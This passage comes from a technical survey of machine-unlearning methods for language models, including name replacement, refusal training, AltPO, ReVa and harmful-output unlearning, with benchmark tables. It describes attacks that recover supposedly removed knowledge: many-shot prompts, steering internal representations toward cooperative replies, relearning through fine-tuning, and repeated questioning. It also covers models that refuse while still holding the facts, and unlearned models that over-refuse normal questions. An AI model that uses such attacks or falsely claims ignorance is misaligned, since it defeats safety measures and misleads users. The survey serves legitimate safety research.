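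They also warn that their tests consist of ordinary prompts and could miss knowledge that a more determined questioner would find, so they published the fine-tuned model and invited others to attack it. Other researchers later got Harry Potter material out of it.

### Twenty replacement names instead of one

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied name replacement to real people. Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau in 1819. The forget set is his Wikipedia article, but the model should forget only what concerns him and still know that Rantzau is in Holstein, which the article also mentions. Gradient ascent can't make this distinction because it lowers the probability of everything in the text, whereas changing Wattenbach's name leaves the town's name in place.

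Liu and colleagues explain why this works with a tool from causal statistics. The facts of Wattenbach's life influence both the text so far, which gives his year of birth, and the next word, which gives his birthplace. Statisticians call such a common influence a confounder. To remove it, one imagines many possible worlds in which Wattenbach led a different life, and averages the predictions over all of them:

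$$p(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y\mid X=x,\,E=e)\;p(E=e)$$

Here $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token and $E$ is the facts about the person. In the real world, the value $e$ includes 1819 and Rantzau, and in another world it might include 1923 and New York. The "do" on the left means somebody has fixed the text from outside, so the text carries no information about which world it comes from.

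A model has learned only a person's real biography, but other people's biographies can stand in for alternative ones. If the software changes "Wilhelm Wattenbach" to "Paul Marston", the model predicts the next word as it would for Paul Marston. Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary gives one replacement per name, so it samples only one alternative. Liu and colleagues average the predictions from 20 replacement names and train the model to match the entire averaged distribution, whereas the original method used only the top token as its label.

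They made two further changes. The first is another way to handle the problem in the "Hi, my name is Jon" example. Wherever the article mentions Wattenbach, they move the probability the model gave to the replacement name back to Wattenbach's name, so the model learns a different life for the same man. In one test without this step, "Donald Trump" replaced the name of the actress Dany Robin. When asked for Robin's birth name, the trained model replied that Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump.

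The second change deals with the rest of the article, which still describes Wattenbach after his name is replaced and might contradict what the model has learned about the replacement person. Liu and colleagues add an instruction to complete the passage about the replacement person. As a result, the trained model invented fewer facts and was harder to jailbreak.

As a useful side effect, averaging makes the model more likely to admit ignorance. Suppose that, under each of 20 names, the model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to some profession and 10 per cent to saying that it doesn't know the person (these figures are invented). If the 20 professions all differ, each averages 3.5 per cent, while the admission of ignorance stays at 10 per cent and becomes the most likely answer. Asked about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist and historian, the model trained on 20 names apologized that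 it could find no information about him. The model trained with the original name change called him a Swiss-Italian mathematician and gave him false dates. According to GPT-4's grading, the version with 20 names admitted ignorance 84 per cent of the time and the original version 49 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 100 people from Wikipedia of whom Llama-2-7B had some knowledge. The table gives their score, out of 100, for how well the model avoided revealing its knowledge after unlearning two people. They repeated the test under two attacks. The first puts up to 100 questions about other people, with normal answers, before the real question. The second adds numbers to the question's internal representation and adjusts them until the model starts its reply cooperatively.

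| Method | Ordinary questions | Many examples first | Adjusted representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget instruction in the prompt | 82.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |
| Original name change | 75.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| One name, with the other changes | 87.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| 20 names, with the other changes | 86.4 | 86.7 | 75.8 |

The forget instruction did better than the original name change when not under attack, but collapsed when attacked. All three versions that changed the weights held up much better, which is an argument for the extra work. The revisions helped on ordinary questions and under the first attack, but under the second the three versions scored within three points of one another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two attacks are a small sample.

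When choosing people for the model to unlearn, they deliberately left out celebrities and former US presidents, because facts about such people occur in so many documents that removing those facts would damage the model. The revised method has therefore succeeded on people far more obscure than Harry Potter, the subject of the original experiment.

On TOFU, they changed book titles as well as names. A title can reveal what a book is about, and the model should keep the ability to work that out, so "Shale Stories" became "Slate Tales". When the task was to forget 20 authors, the original name change failed the test for resemblance to the retrained model. Both revised versions passed, and the one with a single replacement name came closer than the one with 20. A retrained model tends to give one invented answer with some confidence, while averaging over many names spreads the probability evenly.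 A developer can therefore use fewer names to get a model that behaves like the retrained one, or more names to get a model that admits it doesn't know.

The revised method needs no retain set, and it works nearly as well without the private facts. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the people to be forgotten and trained the model on those instead of the Wikipedia articles. A company responding to a deletion request could use this variant without handling the person's true data again. Every version still reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

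### Later comparisons tested half of the method

Several newer comparisons include the original method, but usually without one of its two parts. Liu and colleagues could not obtain the code, so they wrote their own version, which includes the name change but omits the reinforced model. This is reasonable for their purpose because the name change causes most of the forgetting, but the low scores in their tables are for a simplified method.

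Lee and colleagues did the reverse in MUSE. Their version has no dictionary and doesn't fine-tune the baseline model on new labels. They train a reinforced model and combine the two models' probabilities whenever the system generates a token:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

This is the first formula without the ReLU, applied to probabilities instead of raw scores. The operator has to run both models side by side, and both still contain the knowledge to be removed. The table compares the results with those of the original and retrained models, and the ideal privacy score is zero.

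| | News: original | News: unlearned | News: retrained | Books: original | Books: unlearned | Books: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 58.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Questions on the forget set | 63.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 55.7 | 28.9 |
| Questions on the retain set | 55.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 |
| Privacy | −99.8 | 109.6 | 0.0 | −57.5 | 56.5 | 0.0 |

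On the novels, the system stopped reciting the text but answered questions about the story almost as well as before. That agrees with Eldan and Russinovich's finding that the reinforced model achieves little without the dictionary. The system could still answer these questions even though Lee and colleagues had to set $\alpha$ to 256 for the books, against 4 for the news. At 256, any token that gains half a percentage point in the reinforced model loses its whole probability. On the news articles, the system forgot more than the retrained model would have, and lost about half of its knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep. The privacy figures overshot in both cases, so an outsider could tell that something had been removed.

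Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, compare their own method with Who's Harry Potter on the news articles. They copied the Who's Harry Potter results from an earlier paper, and the figures are identical to those in MUSE. The ranking of the two methods depends heavily on the criteria. Pang and colleagues count a method as preserving knowledge if it scores above zero on the retain set. Their own method passes with 1.9, compared with 28.3 for the Who's Harry Potter variant, and then beats it on privacy. A developer who needed a working model would rank the Who's Harry Potter variant higher.

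OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues' software library of unlearning methods and tests, lists forgetting Harry Potter among the tasks that require removing everything about a famous subject, but the Who's Harry Potter method is not among the nine it implements. So none of these comparisons tested the dictionary, the reinforced model and the repairs for consistency together. The evidence for the full combination comes mainly from Eldan and Russinovich's own experiment and from the people who have since examined the model they released.

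## Training on refusals and on plausible false answers

Eldan and Russinovich gave the model a new label for each token of a text. When the forget set consists of questions and answers, a developer can instead replace each whole answer with a refusal or a plausible falsehood. The training may also push the model away from the old answer.

One TOFU question asks what the parents of Takashi Nakamura, an invented author, did for a living. The model has learned that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. The table shows what each kind of training would do with this question, using substitute answers made up for illustration.

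| Training | Makes more probable | Makes less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO | nothing in particular | the original answer |
| Refusals | "I don't know." | nothing in particular |
| Refusals with a preference loss | "I don't know." | the original answer |
| False answers with a preference loss | "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a baker while his mother taught music," and four others | the original answer |
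| Rewritten answers only | "His parents had ordinary jobs, which he rarely discussed." | nothing in particular |
| Smoothed gradient ascent | several harmless answers | the original answer |
| Suppressing rewordings as well | nothing in particular | the original answer and "He was the son of a mechanic and a florist." |

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

*Refusal training* is ordinary fine-tuning with refusals as the labels. Its forget loss is the usual cross-entropy,

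$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y\in D_{IDK}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D_{IDK}$ is a collection of refusals such as "I don't know." Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a natural end. Once the model gives the refusal a probability close to one, the loss is close to zero and the weights stop moving.

However, the loss does little to suppress the original answer directly. The model learns to begin its reply to the question with "I" instead of "Takashi", so it rarely starts the sentence about the mechanic. But if a user asks it to continue "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a", nothing in the loss requires "mechanic" to become less likely, because the training examples never include that text.

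Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, used refusal training on facts that models had learned in pretraining. They picked five answers at random from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and took 16 questions for each. If the answer was Rudyard Kipling, one question might be who wrote the poem "If". They replaced all 80 answers with "I don't know" and added questions the model was still allowed to answer, with their true answers, in a ratio of 15 refusals to 85 true answers. The table shows LLaMA-7B's responses to new questions as percentages, averaged over five choices of what to forget.

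| | Forbidden: correct | Forbidden: refused | Forbidden: other | Permitted: correct | Permitted: refused | Permitted: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 49.9 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| After | 7.0 | 74.3 | 18.7 | 49.8 | 10.2 | 40.0 |

The model also began refusing a tenth of the permitted questions. But the share of correct answers hardly changed, while the share of other answers, most of them presumably wrong, fell by ten points. The model may have learned to refuse when it was unsure, which would be an improvement. The averages can't prove this, because fine-tuning could have taught the model to answer some questions better while it wrongly refused others.

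The training had to include permitted examples. When Ishibashi and Shimodaira trained the model on refusals alone, its accuracy on permitted questions fell to 11.8 per cent, because a model that sees only refusals doesn't learn to distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones. Gradient ascent did worse, and the model answered no questions of either kind correctly.

The other model tested, GPT-J-6B, did worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, when its training included the permitted examples. Its accuracy fell from 65.5 to 55.5 per cent with them, but only to 65.1 per cent without them. LLaMA's score on the same test rose slightly.

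Ishibashi and Shimodaira also tried to extract forbidden facts with indirect prompts. They made a model forget Julius Caesar and asked it to complete sentences about him and people close to him. The model produced only a question mark when a sentence described the last ruler of the Ptolemaic Kingdom and mentioned her relationships with two powerful Romans, but it answered "Cleopatra" when a sentence described her without mentioning the Romans. They count both as successes, since the first prompt concerns Caesar and the second does not. But the two responses also show that the model had retained her name and withheld it in response to a cue, so a refusal from such a model can falsely imply that it lacks the information.

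Later results are consistent with that. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a refusal-trained Llama-2 model rapidly recovered TOFU's forgotten answers when fine-tuned on them again, as did models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. Any model would learn something from this fine-tuning, but a model retrained without those answers gained less.

### Letting the model write its own false answers

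Maini and colleagues also tested a version of refusal training that lowers the probability of the original answer. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to train chatbots on pairs of better and worse responses. Here the refusal is the better response and the original answer is the worse one. The researchers found the training unstable.

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, blame the refusal itself. "I don't know" is very different from anything the model would have said about Takashi Nakamura, so the weights have to change a great deal to produce it. Their method, AltPO, uses a false answer of the same kind as the original. They show the model the question and its true answer, ask for a plausible answer with different facts, and sample five of these. AltPO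 then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{AltPO} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x_f)}{\pi_{ref}(y_a\mid x_f)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)}{\pi_{ref}(y_f\mid x_f)}\right)\right] + w_r\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r)\big]$$

Here $x_f$ is a question from the forget set, $y_f$ its original answer and $y_a$ one of the false answers. The first fraction measures how much more probable the false answer has become since the start of unlearning, when the model was $\pi_{ref}$. The second measures the same for the original answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a number from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that number changes with the difference. The last term is the ordinary training loss on a question $x_r$ and answer $y_r$ from the retain set, with weight $w_r$.

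At the start of training, both fractions equal one, so their logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the forget loss is 13.9. If the false answer then becomes ten times as probable and the original a thousand times less probable, the loss falls to 6.7 and its push to separate the two answers drops to 57 per cent of its initial strength. As in NPO, this push weakens as the unlearning succeeds.

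The loss also concentrates on the words that differ between the two answers. The original answer and the false one about the baker both begin "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a". The probabilities of those shared words cancel out in the difference, so the first word the loss affects is "mechanic" or "baker". Refusal training never reaches this position. Eldan and Russinovich needed a dictionary to find the words that reveal the knowledge, whereas AltPO finds the first one by comparing two sentences.

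Mekala and colleagues tested AltPO by training Llama-2-7B to forget 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. The first two columns of the table are p-values, and a value below 0.05 means the model failed to match the retrained one. Forget quality is TOFU's measure, while the gibberish test compares how often a classifier labels the two models' answers as nonsense. "Sensible" is the share of answers about forgotten authors that GPT-4o mini rated plausible and consistent with the question.

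| Method | Forget quality | Gibberish test | Sensible | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.00004 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Refusals with a preference loss | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

NPO and the refusal method pass the usual test of forget quality, but many of their answers make no sense. TOFU's measure doesn't detect this because it uses the probabilities of fixed sentences, not the text the model writes. NPO's figure of 0.20 is somewhat uncertain, since a second comparison on the same task gave 0.52. AltPO's answers were never gibberish, though the model sometimes altered the author's name slightly.

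Both halves of the loss were necessary. When Mekala and colleagues removed the half that trains against the original answer, the model still wrote sensible false answers, but forget quality fell below one in a billion. The model had learned a new answer without unlearning the old one. When they kept both halves but replaced the preference loss with plain gradient ascent on the original answer, forget quality was 0.14 and only about half of the answers were sensible.

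The number of false answers per question matters too. With one, forget quality was 0.06, just above the threshold. It rose to 0.74 with five and fell to 0.25 with ten. Using more false answers also lowered the average probability the model assigned to its own answers, from 0.99 before unlearning to 0.87 with one, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten.

Mekala and colleagues see this uncertainty as a protection against misinformation, because software could withhold low-confidence answers. That might work on TOFU, where the model has memorized the facts about the permitted authors. It would be harder in ordinary use, since a model often has low confidence in true answers too. Without such a filter, a user who asks about Nakamura's parents gets a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong, as they might from the retrained model. Mekala and colleagues leave practitioners to decide whether the unlearned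 model should refuse or guess.

*ReLearn* (2025) argues against pushing the model away from its original answer and relies instead on training it towards new ones. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, helps to produce the training examples. Llama-2-7B, trained this way to forget 20 TOFU authors, reached a forgetting rate of 0.81 and a retention rate of 0.98, and its answers stayed fluent. AltPO's result without the push measures something different, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. ReLearn's rate measures what the model says, and a model can stop giving an answer to which it still assigns a higher probability than to a false alternative. The examples also differ, so the contrast may have other causes.

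Smoothed gradient ascent, which Pang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, combines the reversed loss on the original answer with ordinary training on several harmless answers. The smoothing rate sets the balance between them. The idea comes from label smoothing, in which a classifier learns from labels that put most of the weight on one answer and spread the rest over others. The harmless answers are meant to stop gradient ascent from making the model produce gibberish.

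### Prompted answers as training labels

Thaker and colleagues suggested an easy way to generate training labels. A developer could give a model an instruction to forget, collect its answers and then fine-tune it to give those answers without the instruction. Formally, the developer samples $y$ from $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$, where $s$ is the instruction and $x$ is the question, and trains the model to make $y$ likely given $x$ alone. The model would then feign ignorance without the instruction, so developers would not have to put it before every conversation, where it can worsen answers to unrelated questions.

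Unlearning could only be as good as the feigned ignorance in the training examples. GPT-4 politely refused to answer, so training on its responses would amount to ordinary refusal training. Llama-2-7B's answers about Harry Potter would need careful filtering because it sometimes denied all knowledge of a potion and then named it.

AltPO comes closest to testing the idea, although its prompt asks for changed facts rather than ignorance. Mekala and colleagues compared substitutes written by the model that knew the fictitious authors in TOFU with those written by a Llama-2-7B that had never seen them. Forget quality was 0.74 with the first and 0.71 with the second, so a model that knows the answer can write substitutes about as useful as those of a model that doesn't, at least when the prompt tells it exactly what to change. The ignorant model's substitutes led to slightly more sensible answers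 after training (0.94 compared with 0.88). They also avoid the risk that a model that follows instructions badly will leave some of the information it is meant to forget in its own training labels.

### Two rankings of the same methods

Dorna and colleagues later compared eight methods for making Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors, tuning each method over 27 trials. Mekala and Dorna, listed first on the AltPO paper, also led this comparison, which makes its poor results for AltPO more credible. All scores run from 0 to 1. The forgetting score rises as the true answers become harder to recover from the model, and the privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one when outsiders try to detect training data. The combined scores are harmonic means, so one low value can pull them down sharply. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not compare the model with an earlier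 copy of itself.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusals | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Refusals with a preference loss | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
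| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

AltPO ranks second when privacy isn't counted, but falls far behind SimNPO when it is. Counting privacy also moves gradient ascent from first place to last. The retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.31, because some true answers are easy to guess. AltPO's higher score of 0.63 means that it gives the true answers a lower probability than a model never trained on the authors would, and an outsider can notice this.

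These results look very different from those in the AltPO paper, where the model was nearly indistinguishable from the retrained one. The choice of settings probably explains part of the gap. Mekala and colleagues chose theirs partly by forget quality, which compares the model with the retrained one. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method for forgetting and utility alone, because a developer wouldn't have a retrained model to consult. That favors settings that make the model forget too much. AltPO can apparently come close to the retrained model, but a developer without one may not know when the model has forgotten enough.

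Plain refusal training scored only 0.08 for forgetting. One component of that score, extraction strength, measures how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. Refusal training changes how the answer begins, so a model given the first half of the original answer can often still finish it. Also training the model against the original answer raised the score to 0.56.

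### When the answer comes back in other words

Training a model against its original answer can also leave the knowledge in place. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama-3.2-1B model trained to forget an invented author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Before unlearning, the model's answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap of the model's answer with it from 1.00 to 0.20. By both measures the unlearning had worked, but when asked which language she writes in, the model output "She mainly writes in English."

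Li and colleagues call the cause the *squeezing effect*. Any probability the original sentence loses must go to other sentences. They argue that most of it goes to sentences the model already gave high probability, and after pretraining these tend to mean the same thing as the original.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the original sentence has a probability of 60 per cent, rewordings that also give English as the answer have 20 per cent, Mandarin has 5 per cent and everything else has 15 per cent. If training removes the original and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the rewordings rise to 50 per cent and Mandarin to 12.5 per cent, so English is still by far the most likely answer.

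Automatic scores that compare wording do not detect this, so Li and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 5 on how naturally they read and, separately, on how much they differed in meaning from the original. The naturalness grade detects the opposite failure, in which gradient ascent made the model answer a question about Nakamura's parents by repeating "always", an answer that scored perfectly on the usual measures.

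Their remedy, called *bootstrapping*, is to unlearn the model's likely rewordings along with the original answer. In one version, the training label shares some of its weight with the other tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability, instead of putting it all on the token in the original answer. Training then makes all of these tokens less likely. In the second version, the model writes complete answers in which it has high confidence, such as "She mainly writes in English", and these are added to the forget set. Li and colleagues report that bootstrapping balances forgetting and keeping knowledge better than earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

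Bootstrapping still doesn't specify what the model should say. It also assumes that the model's confident answers are true, which becomes less certain as unlearning proceeds and the model begins to make things up. AltPO specifies where the lost probability should go, but it directly lowers the probability of only the original sentence, so in principle some of it could still go to a rewording.

### Does the model admit that it doesn't know?

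Gu and colleagues judge an unlearned model by its honesty. It should stay as useful and honest as before on permitted subjects. It is dishonest about the forget target if it confidently gives the forgotten fact, invents a replacement, or refuses at first but drops the refusal when the user asks again. By this definition, AltPO's false answers are failures even when they completely hide the truth, and so are the substitutes in the Harry Potter experiment.

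They tested nine methods on WMDP's biology questions. They first asked about 1,200 questions in free form and counted refusals. After each refusal they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model kept its stance if it said yes or refused again. Multiplying the refusal rate by the share of refusals after which the model kept its stance gives the proportion of all questions on which it refused and stood by the refusal.

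Refusal training did badly because the refusals mostly hid knowledge that the model still had. A version called IDK+AP made an 8-billion-parameter model refuse 15 per cent of the questions, and about a third of those refusals held up after the second question. Accuracy on the multiple-choice form of the test fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent, so practically all the knowledge was still available. On Zephyr-7B, the method also reduced how often the model followed instructions on a permitted test, from 99 to 27 per cent of cases.

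A refusal isn't necessarily a lie, though. Some of the training labels for IDK+AP stated that the model could not provide information about biological weapons, which describes a policy rather than what the model knows. The detector that counted refusals treats these statements the same as "I don't know", but only "I don't know" is untrue if the model still has the knowledge.

Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions. After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced the option's text with "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1 per cent of the time. It had learned to avoid the first four options, regardless of the fifth option's text. In a similar test on Zephyr-7B, they shuffled the options, and the rate for "I don't know" fell to 19.2 per cent, about what random choice among five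 would give.

RMU, which replaces the model's internal representation of the forget set with a random pattern, removed the targeted knowledge effectively and did little harm to general ability. But the resulting model almost never responded with an admission of ignorance. The original Zephyr-7B refused only 1.9 per cent of the questions, although it answered more than a third of the multiple-choice versions wrongly, so there was little such behaviour for RMU to preserve.

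Gu and colleagues therefore add a second step to RMU, which they call ReVa. They give the unlearned model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, with a prompt that urges it to admit uncertainty. They record the model's internal activations just before it replies and average them into a vector $\mathbf r$, which represents the state of being about to refuse. Further training then moves the activations for forget-set texts towards that vector:

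$$\mathcal{L}_{ReVa}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)-c\,\mathbf r\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces for token $t$ of text $x$, $L(x)$ is the number of tokens and $c$ sets the strength. RMU's forget loss is the same, but with a random vector in place of $\mathbf r$. A separate retain loss protects other knowledge. This method also turns prompted answers into training data, but the training copies the model's internal state rather than its words. It uses questions the model can't answer, so it doesn't rely on feigned ignorance.

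The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, in per cent. BLUR is a variant of RMU that gives more protection to the retain set.

| Method | Refused once | Refused twice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

Refusal training after RMU produced as many first refusals as ReVa, but most did not last when the user asked again. ReVa's refusals lasted longer, and its extra training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP. Multiple-choice accuracy after RMU and ReVa was 30.6 per cent, close to guessing, so by that test the model's "I don't know" was also mostly true.

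ReVa works only on a model that has already unlearned the knowledge through RMU. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original model, refusals stayed below 3 per cent and accuracy did not fall. The vector could apparently help a model refuse questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, but could not make it refuse questions when it had that knowledge.

The improvement is limited even after RMU. With ReVa, the model chose "I don't know" in only 7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues rephrased each question over five rounds, and the refusal rate fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 25 per cent in the last. Someone who kept asking would eventually get an answer to most of the questions, though many of those answers would probably be wrong because the model's accuracy was so close to chance.

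## Training against collected examples of harmful output

The fine-tuning methods described so far all start from a known text or a list of facts. When the forget target is a behaviour, such as giving advice on how to hurt people, nobody can identify the documents the model learned it from. Insults, threats and dangerous advice appear all over the web, and a model can also compose harmful answers that no one has written. A developer can still collect examples of harmful answers and train the model against them.

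In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) trained three models against collected examples of harmful output. Each item in their forget set is a question with a harmful answer. The pairs represent harmfulness in general, so the answers don't have to come from the model. Yao and colleagues aim for answers as different as possible from the harmful ones, on both the collected questions and similar new ones. They don't use the usual goal of matching a retrained model, because retraining would require knowing which documents to leave out.

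Such pairs are cheap to collect because users report bad answers and testers can deliberately provoke more, a practice known as red teaming that developers can largely automate. For their experiments, Yao and colleagues took the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions with answers labeled for safety. Their retain set was TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions.

### Three losses in one step

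At each training step $t$, the method changes the weights $\theta_t$ by the gradients of three losses, with weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1\nabla\mathcal{L}_{harm} - \epsilon_2\nabla\mathcal{L}_{random} - \epsilon_3\nabla\mathcal{L}_{normal}$$

If $L(x,y;\theta)$ is the usual loss on answer $y$ to question $x$, the three are

$$\mathcal{L}_{harm} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} L(x,y;\theta_t)$$

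$$\mathcal{L}_{random} = \sum_{x\in D_f}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y'\in Y} L(x,y';\theta_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{normal} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

The first is gradient ascent on the harmful answers. In the second, $Y$ is a set of answers unrelated to the harmful questions, and a developer can take these answers from the retain set. The third compares the model with its original version $\pi_{ref}$ at every token $i$ of a normal answer. The KL divergence is zero when the two give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

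Suppose the question is how to humiliate a classmate, and the collected answer is to spread a cruel rumour. The first loss makes that answer less probable. The second makes an unrelated sentence, such as one about the capital of Australia, more probable after the same question. The third keeps the model's answers to factual questions about Australia unchanged.

The random answers are grammatical, so training on them should help the model to go on forming sentences. They also help when gradient ascent alone has little effect. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful answer and $r$ the gradient of the loss on the random one. For a small step of size $\lambda$, gradient ascent raises the loss on the harmful answer by about $\lambda\|g\|^2$, which is tiny when $g$ is small. With the random answer, the rise is about

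$$\lambda\|g\|^2 - \lambda\, g\cdot r .$$

If $r$ points roughly opposite to $g$, the second part adds to the first and shrinks more slowly as $g$ gets smaller. Yao and colleagues choose the answers at random, so they can't guarantee that any will have this property.

In the experiments, ordinary training on the normal answers did not preserve the model's abilities well enough, but training it to match the original model's probabilities did. The format of the normal examples also matters. If the harmful examples are questions and the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to write nonsense after any question. It would then appear to have unlearned harmful output even though it had only learned to recognize the question format.

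### What the models answered afterwards

Yao and colleagues trained each model for about 1,000 batches of one or two pairs, then tested it on 200 harmful questions from the training data and 200 new ones. A classifier flagged the harmful answers. The last column of the table is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to new questions, and a very low value means the model mostly repeats itself. Training included the third loss for all the unlearned models.

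| Model | Training | Harmful, old questions | Harmful, new questions | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | none | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
| | without random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| | with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |
| OPT-2.7B | none | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.81 |
| | without random answers | 1.5% | 4% | 0.27 |
| | with random answers | 3% | 4% | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 54% | 51.5% | 0.36 |
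| | without random answers | 2% | 1% | 0.96 |
| | with random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.17 |

Harmful answers became rare, but most replies were blank or meaningless. The random answers made OPT-1.3B's output far more varied and Llama-2-7B's far more repetitive, so their effect on a model's language is hard to predict.

The new questions came from the test portion of PKU-SafeRLHF and probably resemble the training questions in style and subject. Yao and colleagues expect the classifier to be accurate because it was trained on the same dataset, but it might miss kinds of harm that the dataset leaves out. TruthfulQA likewise supplied both the retain set and the questions used to check whether the models were still useful.

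Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behaviour, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. They trained the same models against false answers to misleading questions, and Llama-2-7B's rate of false answers to new misleading questions fell from 45.5 to 8.5 per cent. The model can't have learned the facts, since nobody gave it the right answers. As they explain, it only had to learn which kinds of question to respond to. A model could stop giving harmful answers in the same way, by recognizing harmful questions, which would be suppression rather than forgetting.

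### Why bad examples are enough, and why they produce nonsense

The usual way to make a chatbot safe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers for the chatbot to imitate, and they also compare pairs of its outputs. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the chatbot for answers that the second model scores highly. To make a harmful word unlikely, RLHF has to make better words more probable, whereas gradient ascent lowers the harmful word's probability directly and needs no example of a better one.

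Yao and colleagues compared unlearning with full RLHF on OPT-1.3B. RLHF reduced the rate of harmful answers to new questions from 53 to 7.5 per cent, while unlearning reduced it to 3 per cent without random answers and 7 per cent with them. Unlearning took about 2 per cent of the computing time that RLHF did. However, they ran RLHF mostly on default settings, and it has a broader aim, since it also trains the model to give helpful replies. Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with little money should stop the bad answers first, because one harmful reply among hundreds of good ones can destroy a user's trust.

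A collection of bad answers contains no information about good ones, so the model may end up writing nonsense or, for a while, other harmful answers. In a trial of gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, the model was still producing insults after about 200 batches, although the loss on the forget set had risen above 60. It replied with blank space only after about 1,000 batches. Until then, the squeezing effect had presumably moved the probability to other harmful answers. By the end of such training, a model answered a harmless question about European languages by repeating the word "Answer". Yao and colleagues therefore keep training well after the loss has risen sharply, and use the third loss to protect normal answers.

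If blank replies are unacceptable, a developer can replace the random answers with a fixed refusal. On OPT-1.3B, this produced varied text, with harmful output rates of 1 and 3 per cent. Software could also detect nonsense in the output and substitute a refusal, without any change to training. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may make a model refuse normal questions.

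### Subtracting what toxic training adds

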